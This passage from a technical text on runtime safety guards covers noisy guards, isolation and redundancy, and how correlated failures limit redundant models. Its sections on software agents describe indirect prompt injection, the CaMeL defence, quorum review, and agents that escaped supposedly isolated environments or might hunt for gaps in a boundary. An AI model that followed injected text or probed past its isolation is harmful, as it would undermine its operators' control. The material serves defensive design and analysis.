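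The proof says less about the case where the lane estimate is wrong too. Suppose the network misses an obstacle straight ahead and also places the lane boundary so that the obstacle seems to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex only releases the throttle. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error leads to an unsafe action by itself, $f_2$ the same for a missed obstacle, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane error misleads the guard. When both errors occur, the probability of an unsafe action is $f_1$ with Perception Simplex and

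$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

with Synergistic Simplex. If the three values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.51, against 0.91 with no guard. In the 2026 paper Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway. The second point is fair, but the increase is marginal only if $f_3$ is small or the two errors rarely coincide. In their tests one end-to-end network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so low sun or snow might well cause both errors at once.

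### Ten attempts at a five percent test

If the guard never admits an unsafe plan, as the proof for the second link assumes, asking the network for another plan is harmless. But a guard that relies on noisy measurements will sometimes admit an unsafe plan, and every retry adds another chance of this happening. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, an unreviewed preprint labelled "Draft v0.5". It contains no experiments, so its value depends on its proofs, most of which are short, and on how well its assumptions fit real systems.

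Suppose people block every route through the warehouse, so that whatever the network proposes is unsafe. The guard tests each route with a separate noisy measurement and wrongly admits an unsafe route with probability $\alpha = 0.05$. The network keeps proposing routes until one passes. If the measurement errors are independent, the probability that an unsafe route passes within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^k,$$

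which is 40 percent for 10 attempts and 92 percent for 50. The network need not be trying to defeat the guard. Many planners normally generate several candidates and use the first or best one that passes.

The probability that an unsafe route gets through depends on how the guard's errors are related. It stays at 5 percent if one measurement error affects all ten tests equally, and reaches 50 percent if the errors never coincide. Engineers who tested the guard on single proposals would correctly measure a 5 percent error rate in every case, so they could not tell from that rate how often the cart would take an unsafe route. Better guards have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a guard misses one unsafe proposal in 100,000 and the network can submit 100, an unsafe one gets through about once in 1,000 such situations.

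### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues solve this by having the guard decide which actions it will admit before the network chooses one. Let $\hat A$ be this set, and let $V(x)$ contain the actions that are viable in the true state $x$, meaning that they keep the system safe and leave the fallback controller able to take over. The guard fails if $\hat A$ contains even one action outside $V(x)$. Their first theorem says that

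$$\max_{\text{networks}} P(\text{a non-viable proposal is executed}) = P(\hat A \not\subseteq V(x)).$$

The system executes only proposals in $\hat A$, so no network can do worse than the right-hand side. The worst possible network reaches that bound by choosing a non-viable action whenever $\hat A$ contains one. A limit on how often non-viable proposals get through therefore holds for every network if and only if it also limits the probability that $\hat A$ contains a non-viable action. In the warehouse example with ten independent tests, that probability is 40 percent.

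Over a period of operation, the probability of a safety violation is at most

$$\sum_t \bar\alpha_t + \eta,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ limits the probability of a faulty set at decision $t$, and $\eta$ limits the probability that the fallback or the design-time analysis fails. This second result works in one direction only, since a system can stay safe by luck after a non-viable action. The sum is demanding. At ten decisions a second, a target of $10^{-9}$ per hour leaves less than $3 \times 10^{-14}$ for each decision.

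The guard can avoid adding up the risks from every step by tracking the set $C$ of all states consistent with its observations and admitting only actions that are viable in every one of them. If it computes this exactly, the limit becomes $\Gamma + \eta$, where $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state is outside $C$ at any time during the period. A braking guard with a 2-metre margin already works this way. If it reads 38.4 metres, the true distance could be anywhere from 36.4 to 40.4 metres, and a command that is safe at 36.4 metres is safe at all of those distances.

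The same reasoning applies to missed obstacles. If a lidar detector is guaranteed to report a car only within 21 metres, $C$ must include an unseen car just beyond that distance whenever the detector reports nothing. The speed limit in Perception Simplex keeps the self-driving car safe in that state too. Engineers can therefore allow for unreported obstacles, provided they have established where the detector is guaranteed to report them.

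### The assumptions in real systems

The network must be isolated so that it can reach the motors only through the guard. It must also be unable to supply information that could make the set $\hat A$ unsafe. Synergistic Simplex doesn't meet the second condition, because its guard uses the network's lane estimates. An operator who retrains that network every month would have to re-verify the quality of its lane detection each time.

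The limit $\eta$ on fallback failures has to hold for every possible network, including one that constantly triggers the fallback. Wan and colleagues write that the network affects only performance, never the safety limit. This is true in theory because $\eta$ already covers the worst case, but a real fallback may not achieve a useful $\eta$ unless engineers also limit how often the network triggers it.

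A third assumption is a technical condition that holds automatically when the network chooses from a finite list of actions, as it does with digital commands.

The limit $\Gamma$ also has to hold for every network. A sensor with a fixed maximum error meets this requirement because its error doesn't depend on which network is driving. A limit from conformal methods calibrated on one network's journeys may not hold for the next version, which may take the cart into other aisles at other speeds. The chance of at least one error also grows as the guard combines more measurements. If thirteen independent intervals each contain the true value 95 percent of the time, all thirteen are correct together only 51 percent of the time.

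The theorem covers one guard on one path to the actuators, so a car with separate guards for steering and braking needs a new analysis. The simplest Simplex design is a special case, with one proposal per step and an exactly known state. In practice, the assumption that the state is known exactly is the weak point. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found that the assumptions stated for safety guarantees are mostly about models and rarely about perception.

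### Two situations that look alike

The second theorem by Wan and colleagues limits what any guard can achieve with given observations. Take two situations and an action that is safe in one and unsafe in the other. For the cart, the aisle ahead is either empty or contains a crouching person in a cloud of dust, and the action is to drive in at full speed. Then

$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

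Here $\bar\alpha$ is the probability that the guard's set contains an unsafe action when the person is there, and $\beta$ is the probability that the guard refuses to let the cart drive in when the aisle is empty. $\delta$ measures how well the guard's data distinguish the two situations. It is the largest amount by which the probability of any event in the data differs between them. $\delta$ is 0 if the data have the same distribution in both situations and 1 if they always reveal which situation it is.

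In the proof, the guard admits the action with probability at most $\bar\alpha$ when the person is there. When the aisle is empty, the guard's data can raise that probability by at most $\delta$, so $1 - \beta \le \bar\alpha + \delta$.

Suppose one lidar scan reports an object with probability 0.6 if the person is there and 0.1 if the aisle is empty, so that $\delta = 0.5$. A guard that lets the cart in after every clear scan has $\bar\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and the three numbers add up to exactly 1. If the designer requires $\bar\alpha = 0.001$, then by the theorem the guard must refuse at least 49.9 percent of the time in an empty aisle. The actual refusal rate is 99.8 percent, because 40 percent of scans are clear even with a person there, so the guard can let the cart in after only one clear scan in 400.

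Wan and colleagues list three ways to operate safely despite the ambiguity. Engineers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by fencing off the aisle. The guard can allow only actions that are safe in both situations. If no action is safe in both, the guard can hand control to the fallback.

### Slowing down and looking again

They also write that the theorem rules out resolving the ambiguity during operation. That is too broad, because the limit applies to the observations available for one decision. Slowing down is safe in both situations and gives the cart time for more observations, which can raise $\delta$.

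Suppose the guard takes 20 scans and lets the cart into the aisle if at most four of them show an object. If the scans are independent, the guard wrongly admits the cart about 0.03 percent of the time when a person is there and wrongly refuses it about 4 percent of the time when the aisle is empty. At ten scans a second, the 20 scans take two seconds. In that time the cart travels 4 metres at 2 metres per second, but only 1 metre at 0.5 metres per second, and it can stop within 17 centimetres from the lower speed.

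But successive scans from the same place are seldom independent. If the dust hides the person from one angle, it probably hides them in the next scan too. Moving closer or to one side helps more than repeating the same view. Wan and colleagues show that, under a standard model of random measurement noise, $\delta$ grows at most with the square root of the number of observations, and stays at zero if the two situations produce identical readings from every available view.

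Some recent guards account for this gradual gain of information. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), a robot infers a person's intentions from their behaviour and stops guarding against actions that have become improbable. It can then move more freely, but its safety depends on the inference being accurate. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee for each moment from one for a whole mission. If a robot has a 99.9 percent chance of being safe at each of 1,000 independent moments, it has only a 37 percent chance of being safe at all of them. The paper's guard is therefore designed to limit the risk over the whole mission.

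The reply to the theorem is a good one for a warehouse cart, which can nearly always slow down. It is weaker for a car on a motorway, where braking is itself risky, and it fails when the information comes too late.

The protection a guard can guarantee therefore depends on the distance from which it is certain to detect an obstacle. The cart, which needs 1.4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, can safely approach a stationary obstacle at no more than 1.6 metres per second if that distance is 1 metre, and 1.1 if it is half a metre. If none of the cart's sensors register a glass door, the distance is zero, and slowing down to look again doesn't help. Engineers can mark the door on the cart's map. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that mechanical design can reduce the consequences of a failure independently of perception. For example, a soft bumper and a low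 speed limit would make a collision with the door less harmful.

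## Isolating the learned part so that it cannot bypass the guard

The warehouse cart's guard protects people only if every command to the motors passes through it. Suppose an engineer gave the camera network's program a direct connection to the motor controller for a test and never removed it. The network could then drive the cart at full speed while the guard correctly rejected every proposal it received. The proof that a guarded system stays within its safe states and the theorem by Wan and colleagues about guards with uncertain perception both assume that no such connection exists.

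### The no-bypass condition

A guarded system meets the no-bypass condition if the learned part has no route to the actuators, or to the guard's memory and processor time, except through the guard. Memory and time matter because a learned part can disable a guard without going around it. A program that can write to the guard's memory can change the stopping distance from 1.4 metres to 0.14. A program that keeps the processor busy for half a second delays the guard by that long, and a cart moving at 2 metres per second travels a metre in that time. Ordinary software errors can cause both, so the condition matters even without an attacker.

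The idea comes from computer security. In 1972, James Anderson's planning study for the US Air Force described a reference monitor, which checks programs' attempts to use data or devices. The system must invoke the monitor on every attempt, programs must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. The cart's stopping-distance program is only a few lines long, so it easily meets the size requirement. But the operating system controls which programs can write to the guard's memory, so it has to be small enough too. The seL4 kernel is small enough for a correctness proof, whereas the Linux source code has tens of millions of lines.

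### Dividing one computer

Engineers can put the network and the guard on separate computers, joined by a link that carries only measurements and proposals. The second computer adds weight and needs space and power that a drone or small robot may not have to spare. Engineers can instead run both programs on one computer divided by a separation kernel, which Rushby proposed in 1981. The kernel makes each program behave as though it had its own machine, connected to the others only by the lines that the designer has provided. A hypervisor does much the same for whole operating systems, running each in its own virtual machine.

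Memory partitioning uses hardware to block any access outside the region assigned to a program. Engineers also have to restrict direct memory access, which could bypass this protection. Time partitioning gives each program fixed slots. If the guard has the first 2 milliseconds of every 10, the network can't delay it by running too long. ARINC 653, a standard for avionics software, specifies both kinds of partitioning. On multicore processors, however, programs on different cores still share the memory bus and often a cache, so a network that moves a lot of data can slow down a guard on another core. Some hypervisors therefore also divide the cache and reserve memory bandwidth.

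For cars, the corresponding requirement in ISO 26262 is freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one part cannot make another part violate a safety requirement. Engineers have to consider timing, memory and the exchange of information, including messages that arrive late, twice or corrupted. The guard also has to reject old proposals, because one that was safe half a second ago may be unsafe now. Freedom from interference doesn't cover wrong proposals that arrive intact and on time, so the guard still has to catch those.

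### A network and its guard on one chip

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built this arrangement for two physical machines in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, using AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chips and the CLARE hypervisor. One virtual machine runs Linux and a neural network. The other reads the sensors needed for safety, runs the guard and the fallback controller, and drives the motors.

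One of the machines is a pendulum that a motor-driven arm keeps upright. A network with 769 parameters receives measurements from the safe side and returns a command, but has no access to any hardware in the control loop. Every 2 milliseconds the guard calculates an instability index,

$$x^T P x,$$

where $x$ contains the two angles and their rates of change, and the matrix $P$ describes a region from which the fallback controller can recover. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and gives control back once it falls below 0.1, which prevents chatter. The guard also checks whether the network's answers are arriving on time, because Linux doesn't guarantee that they will.

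In 10,000 measurements, the complete loop through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, against a limit of 4. The margin is thin, but a late answer only causes the fallback to take over. In a trial with a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability and the fallback recovered it.

The guard checks the current state, but the proof requires it to check the state that the proposed command would lead to. Without that prediction, even perfect isolation would not give this pendulum the full guarantee, because one bad command could take it beyond recovery before the guard reacts. Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out because time and computing resources were tight and the calculated region was conservative, and they never saw such a failure in their experiments.

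The other machine is a rover that drives along corridors. Its safe side controls the lidar and the motors and has no internet connection, while the learned network's side has the camera and internet access. Two buffers carry messages between the sides, and only one side can write to each buffer. More than 99 percent of 10,000 round trips between the two sides took 10 microseconds or less. As obstacles get closer, the guard limits the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1 metre per second, and then stops it. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle.

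To simulate an attack, Nesti and colleagues doubled the network's speed commands from outside. The guard reduced the speed wherever the rover came too close to a wall, and the rover finished the course. But the doubled commands still went through the permitted channel, so the experiment tested the guard but hardly tested the isolation. They write that doubling the commands might not be a proper cyber-attack.

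The rover's safe side also runs Linux and ROS 2, a robotics framework, partly because they support the sensors' drivers. The team removed unnecessary services, but the remaining software is far too large to verify. They also report unexpected behaviour, which they attribute to the framework's intricate code. The pendulum's safe side needs only a small real-time operating system, one processor core and 256 megabytes of memory, which is much closer to what Anderson had in mind.

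### Instructions and data in the same text

Partitioning memory is not enough for a software agent, which is a language model that calls tools to read files or send email. The agent receives both its instructions and outside content as text. If a supplier's message contains a request for the customer list, the model may treat it as an instruction from its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

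CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, keeps the two kinds of text apart. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. For example, a manager might ask an agent to send the shift supervisor the delivery date from a supplier's message.

1. A planning model receives the manager's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the message. It writes a short program that fetches the message, extracts the date and sends it to the supervisor.
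2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes every tool call.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and extracts the date. The planning model never receives its output.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a rule in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Text in the message therefore can't add a step to the program. It can still make the second model return the wrong date or, if the program takes an email address from the message, the wrong address. A rule can block internal data from being sent to an address that came from outside, but no label shows that a date is wrong.

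The interpreter acts as the reference monitor. The guarantee rests on an argument from the design, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that the original CaMeL paper named its lack of formality as a limitation. Their extension translates the planning model's program into a finite-state model and checks it against temporal-logic rules before any tool runs. For example, a rule might require approval before any step that disconnects a computer from the network. The finite-state model lets a loop repeat any number of times, so the check may reject some safe programs.

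CaMeL also makes agents less useful, because the planning model has to write the whole program before it knows what any tool will return. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured the loss with five language models on 112 multi-step professional tasks. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models.

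On a separate benchmark with 949 attack cases per model, CaMeL reduced the average share of successful attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. Most of that improvement came from two older models. For GPT-4.1, the share fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the case for using CaMeL with such a model depends on the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed against GPT-5.5.

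The guarantee doesn't carry over to several agents that work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove this for agents arranged in a hierarchy, if any tool returns untrusted data and users can make a fairly ordinary range of requests. In their tests, all the attacks that still succeeded involved text that one agent had passed to another. When they also separated instructions from data in that text, no attack succeeded, and the share of completed tasks fell by another 3.2 percentage points. The absence of successes in 949 cases rules out only success rates above about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and only for attacks like those in the benchmark.

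### Proofs and measurements

Other recent designs place a check between an agent and actions with larger consequences. GURU, from the US company MSBAI, automates engineering and operations work such as aerodynamic simulation and satellite tracking. Learned models propose actions, and a rules engine checks each consequential one for inconsistent units, out-of-range values and broken safety limits. A validated reference, such as an established physics solver, then makes the final decision. Language models translate the user's request into a structured form but make no consequential decisions.

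Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, report that the share of aerodynamic simulations reaching a stable solution on unfamiliar aircraft shapes rose from under 1 percent to 74 percent over 100 cases, which is evidence that the system is useful. For the rules engine, they cite an experiment on an earlier version, where switching off the rules lowered a measure of mesh quality from 98 to 85 percent. Neither result measures how often an unsafe action would get through. They acknowledge that the gate for controlling a nuclear reactor is still a research target, and that in simulations with many aircraft, the controller treats keeping them apart as only one of several objectives, with no verified constraint to enforce it.

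*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) covers agents that change cloud-computing systems. An agent submits a proposed change with its evidence, and a panel of two to seven language models reviews it. The reviewers cannot make changes themselves, and each signs its vote. A gate independently works out which models should have been on the panel, checks the signatures and the result, and only then makes the change.

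He and Yu sketch a proof that no change can happen without a valid set of votes. The sketch assumes that nobody has stolen the signing keys and that the gate handles every change, which is the central part of the no-bypass condition. They do argue that an attacker couldn't reuse an approval for a different change, replay an old one or choose a panel more likely to approve.

He and Yu do not claim to prove that approved changes are safe. In tests of their prototype on synthetic scenarios, an agent that reviewed its own proposals approved 18.5 percent of the unsafe ones, while the panel approved 0.3 percent. The panel's rate rose to 8.4 percent when they simulated reviewers whose errors were fully correlated. The tests used only 120 different unsafe scenarios, each run five times. Even if the panel had approved none of 120 independent unsafe cases, that would rule out only rates above about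 2.5 percent. The panel also took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds in a typical case, which is acceptable for a configuration change but far too slow for braking.

| Design | Support for the claim that nothing bypasses the check | Support for the claim that admitted actions are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Two virtual machines on one chip | Hypervisor configuration; no reported attempt to break out | Calculated region for the pendulum; speed limits set by experiment for the rover |
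| CaMeL | Argument from the design, for a single agent | Measured attack rates; depends on the rules for tool calls |
| GURU | Design, with parts still unbuilt | Validated solvers in some uses; research target for reactors |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | Proof sketch that assumes the gate handles every change | Measured on synthetic scenarios |

### Actions that nobody can list

Engineers can describe the cart's unsafe states with a few numbers: its speed, its braking rate and the distance to the nearest object ahead. This description holds whatever the network proposes. A language model could even choose the cart's destinations without weakening the guard, provided that its only tool is a command such as "go to aisle 7". If it also had a tool for editing the guard's settings, the no-bypass condition would fail.

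Engineers often can't write such a description for an agent that produces code or messages. He and Yu give the example of an agent that deletes a folder of backups to free up disk space. The command is valid and the agent has permission to use it, but the deletion is disastrous if no other backups exist. Engineers can read and verify fixed rules, but in the tests a set of them approved 34.7 percent of the unsafe changes. The panel catches far more, but it consists of learned components whose reliability engineers know only from tests. He and Yu recommend using both, with the rules first. That seems sensible, although the safety argument then relies on the panel for everything the rules miss.

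Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to guard. A rule can check the recipient of an email, but a click might log in or delete data, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues therefore left out CaMeL's rules for tool calls when they adapted it to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), and they expect any defence against misleading data in this setting to be probabilistic. The planning model's programs have to cover what might appear on the screen, so they averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on a benchmark where each tool has a defined purpose. The adapted agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Misleading content on the screen still can't add steps, but it can influence which planned branch runs.

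Designers can often limit what an agent affects without defining every harmful action or knowing much about what the agent might do. They can let it edit a copy of the code that stays out of the live system until a person approves the changes. A file system can hold deleted files for 30 days, and a payment tool can refuse any sum above a fixed limit. These measures help less with messages, because the sender can't take back what someone has already read, so safety depends on checking each message before it is sent.

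### The boundary as a trusted component

In 2026, AI agents reached external systems from environments that their developers believed were isolated. If a safety argument relies on isolation, the boundary is a trusted component and needs a stated guarantee, conditions and evidence like any other. The boundary includes the kernel or hypervisor, its configuration, every permitted connection, and any passwords or keys the agent can reach. A proof that the kernel enforces its configuration correctly does not establish isolation if the configuration gives the virtual machine running the neural network access to the motors.

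Even a brief gap can outweigh a good guard. With the earlier figures for the cart, one unsafe proposal in 10,000 hours and one miss by the guard in 100,000, unsafe commands get through at $10^{-9}$ per hour. If a configuration error connects the network directly to the motors for one hour in every 1,000, the gap adds

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7} \text{ unsafe commands per hour,}$$

which is a hundred times the rate through the guard.

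This calculation treats the gap and the unsafe command as independent. That is reasonable for a network that only outputs a speed and a steering angle, because it cannot look for a gap. An agent that can write and run programs may try one route after another when something blocks its task, so it could find and use a gap that is rarely open. Its developers therefore have to test the boundary by trying to get through it, and test again whenever someone adds a tool, device or connection. They should also repeat the test for each new model, because a more capable one may find a gap that the last one missed. The cart's operator can skip this test after a monthly retraining if the new network runs in the same partition with the same permissions.

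## Redundant components and failures they share

Isolation keeps a faulty component from disturbing the others, but two isolated components can still make the same mistake. This limits a popular idea, which is to combine several mediocre components into one very reliable system. Take the 3 percent error rate from the National Academies' comparison. Put six person detectors with that rate on the warehouse cart, and have the cart brake if any of them reports a person. It then misses a person only if all six do, and if their errors are independent, the probability is

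$$0.03^6 \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$$

per encounter. A cart that meets 100 people an hour would need eight such detectors to stay below $10^{-9}$ per hour.

If each of the six detectors falsely reports a person in 3 percent of empty aisles, braking on any single report would cause unnecessary braking in 17 percent of them. A majority vote would reduce these false alarms but would need 17 detectors to bring the probability of a miss below $10^{-9}$ per encounter.

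### One error in ten with a shared cause

A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly separate components for one shared reason. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. A channel is one of the redundant components, and $p$ is its probability of failing. The model assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's failures comes from causes that strike every channel at once, and that the rest are independent. The probability that all $n$ channels fail together is then approximately

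$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^n.$$

| Channels | Independent errors | 1 percent of errors shared | 10 percent of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.0012 | 0.0037 |
| 3 | 0.000027 | 0.00033 | 0.0030 |
| 6 | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.00030 | 0.0030 |

If a tenth of the errors have a shared cause, the joint rate cannot fall below $\beta p$, or 0.3 percent, even with a hundred channels. Six detectors could reach a joint rate of $10^{-9}$ only if fewer than about one error in 110 million had a shared cause, because independent errors alone account for most of that rate.

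Redundancy has worked well in hardware because separate parts usually wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this success doesn't carry over directly to software, which fails because of design faults. Every copy of a program has the same faults, as Ariane 5's two identical units did. N-version programming tries to avoid this by having separate teams write programs from one specification. The system runs them all and takes the majority answer.

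### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students had instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

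Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, this would happen on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that revisits the data. One program from Irvine failed on only 936 inputs, but these included all 323 on which one program from Virginia failed. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one input.

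About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it give the wrong answer in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to subtle points of geometry and numerical analysis, not to flaws in the specification.

They had tested one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They therefore concluded only that an N-version system may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, and did not rule out the method.

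### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how failures can coincide even if the programmers never meet. They define $\theta(x)$ as the share of all programmers who might do the job whose program would fail on input $x$. The probability that two programs chosen at random both fail on a random input is

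$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If the programs failed independently, only the first term on the right would remain. The second term, the variance of $\theta$, is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so in that case the programs will fail together more often than independent programs would.

The same reasoning applies to the cart's detectors. Let 5 percent of the people it meets be crouching or lying down, and let each detector miss 41 percent of those and 1 percent of everyone else. The average is still 3 percent. For any given person, let the six detectors err independently, with no common bug or shared part. They all miss the same person with probability

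$$0.05 \times 0.41^6 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-4},$$

which is more than 300,000 times the figure at the start of this section. Adding detectors still helps here, and twenty would bring the probability below $10^{-9}$. If one person in a thousand is invisible to every detector, though, the joint rate can't fall below 0.001.

Eckhardt and Lee analyzed majority voting under several assumed distributions of difficulty, because nobody had real data. In one, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and only a tenth of the programs fail on even the hardest inputs. If versions failed independently, five would bring the failure probability below $10^{-9}$, but under the model it takes 17. In another, half of the programs or more fail on a few inputs, and no number of versions brings the system's failure probability below $5 \times 10^{-6}$, because adding versions makes a wrong majority more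 likely on inputs where most programs fail.

They also doubted that a single correlation number could capture effects that vary from input to input. The same doubt applies to $\beta$. If an engineer measures it on ordinary days in the warehouse, the value may be far too low for a dusty day.

### Errors that learned models share

Learned components can fail on the same inputs for additional reasons. Two networks trained on the same photographs are missing the same examples. If the annotators left people on the floor unlabelled, both networks learn to ignore them. Developers also often build both networks from the same pretrained model or with the same architecture. An image altered to fool one network often fools others too, so an attacker may not need access to every channel.

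Recent measurements of how far separately built models share errors mostly concern language models, and they don't show how often two pedestrian detectors miss the same person. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second collection of questions, with 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Part of this agreement may have nothing to do with shared training, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but the reason makes little difference to a designer who relies on a vote.

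In the larger collection, a shared developer and a shared base architecture were each associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement. Buying models from different companies therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. If that holds for detectors too, then as each channel improves, redundancy will help less than one would expect from the individual error rates.

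*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. All 15 were wrong on 1.6 percent of the questions. If their errors were independent, that would happen only about once in 33,000 questions, even if every model were wrong half the time.

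Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies on 568 questions. If the models are equally accurate, averaging three forecasts with that correlation reduces error variance by only about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were uncorrelated. The paper contrasts 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so different questions may explain part of the gap.

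### Different sensors and different methods

Designers can do better by choosing channels that tend to fail on different inputs. Three networks that share one camera all fail when mud covers the lens. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) similarly argues that three different AI models on a panel still share a single cause of failure if they all read the same corrupted data stream. Adding a second physical sensor removes the dependence on one source. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, give the example of checking a car's satellite position against landmarks that its cameras recognise. They also warn that a forged satellite signal can fool redundant sensors if the attacker matches it to the car's motion.

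Another option is to vary the components' methods or training data. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests combining a neural network, a decision tree and a rule-based system, or training the same kind of network on different subsets of the data. Using subsets probably helps less, because the networks still share the labelling rules and any gaps in the full dataset. In the slides *AI for Cybersecurity vs. Cybersecure AI*, Esteves-Veríssimo argues that systems built only from similar learned parts cannot give strong assurance, and favours hybrid systems.

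Bansal and colleagues pair a learned detector with a lidar detector that uses a different sensor and method. The lidar detector misses obstacles that are too low or too narrow for its beams, while the learned detector misses those that look unlike its training images. The lidar detector should therefore detect most people the learned one misses. Both will still miss some people, such as someone in a very dark coat in fog.

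With two channels there is no majority, but the system can compare their outputs and do something safe when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway installation in the Gothenburg area that turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results. The slat and flap control of the Airbus A310 disconnected when its channels disagreed, because the aircraft could land safely without it. A comparison catches two wrong answers only if they differ, so its value depends on how often both channels are wrong in the same way. Comparing two typical models from Kim and colleagues' smaller collection would miss the error on 60 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Eckhardt and Lee count even a detected disagreement as a failure when the system has no safe state to go to.

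Testers can measure how much two channels' failures overlap by running one channel on the other's mistakes. If the camera network misses 300 of 10,000 people and the laser scanner detects all 300, testers can be 95 percent confident that the scanner misses fewer than 1 percent of the people the network misses. Since the network misses 3 percent of people, the pair misses at most about 3 in 10,000. Testers could claim the same limit if they tested the pair together on 10,000 people and it missed nobody, so keeping separate records does not make low failure rates easier to demonstrate.

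But testers can use the records to choose which cases to stage. If they stage 30,000 encounters in which the network misses the person, and the scanner detects the person every time, the bound falls to 3 in a million, provided the staged cases resemble the network's misses in service. After the network is retrained, it may miss different people, so the testers have to collect its mistakes again.

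### What partial independence buys

Redundancy can be worth having even when it is imperfect. In the beta-factor table, when a tenth of the errors are shared, a second detector cuts the miss rate from 3 percent to 0.37 percent, an eightfold reduction. A third brings it to 0.30 percent, and further detectors add almost nothing. The lower miss rate also means that a guard behind the detectors has fewer unsafe proposals to catch.

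There is evidence that voting among redundant programs helps even when their failures are not independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Yet in simulated majority votes for every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a preprint by Nogueira and colleagues in which a vote of five programs from different models produced a gain, but less than half of what would be expected if failures were independent.

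Much of the average improvement comes from outvoting one bad program among the 48, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the 387. Any two good programs outvote it. Most of the other failures seem to come from one shared mistake. The published counts are consistent with about 18 programs failing on roughly the same 419 inputs, and Ron and colleagues trace the main fault to programs that computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. On those inputs, a single program fails with probability 0.375 and a vote of three with probability 0.31. Voting therefore protects well against one bad component but only weakly against a shared misconception. The Colombian result also shows that a vote that includes many weaker models can do worse than the best model alone.

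### Splitting an integrity requirement

ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Under its rules for ASIL decomposition, engineers can assign a requirement to two redundant elements and develop each to a lower level.

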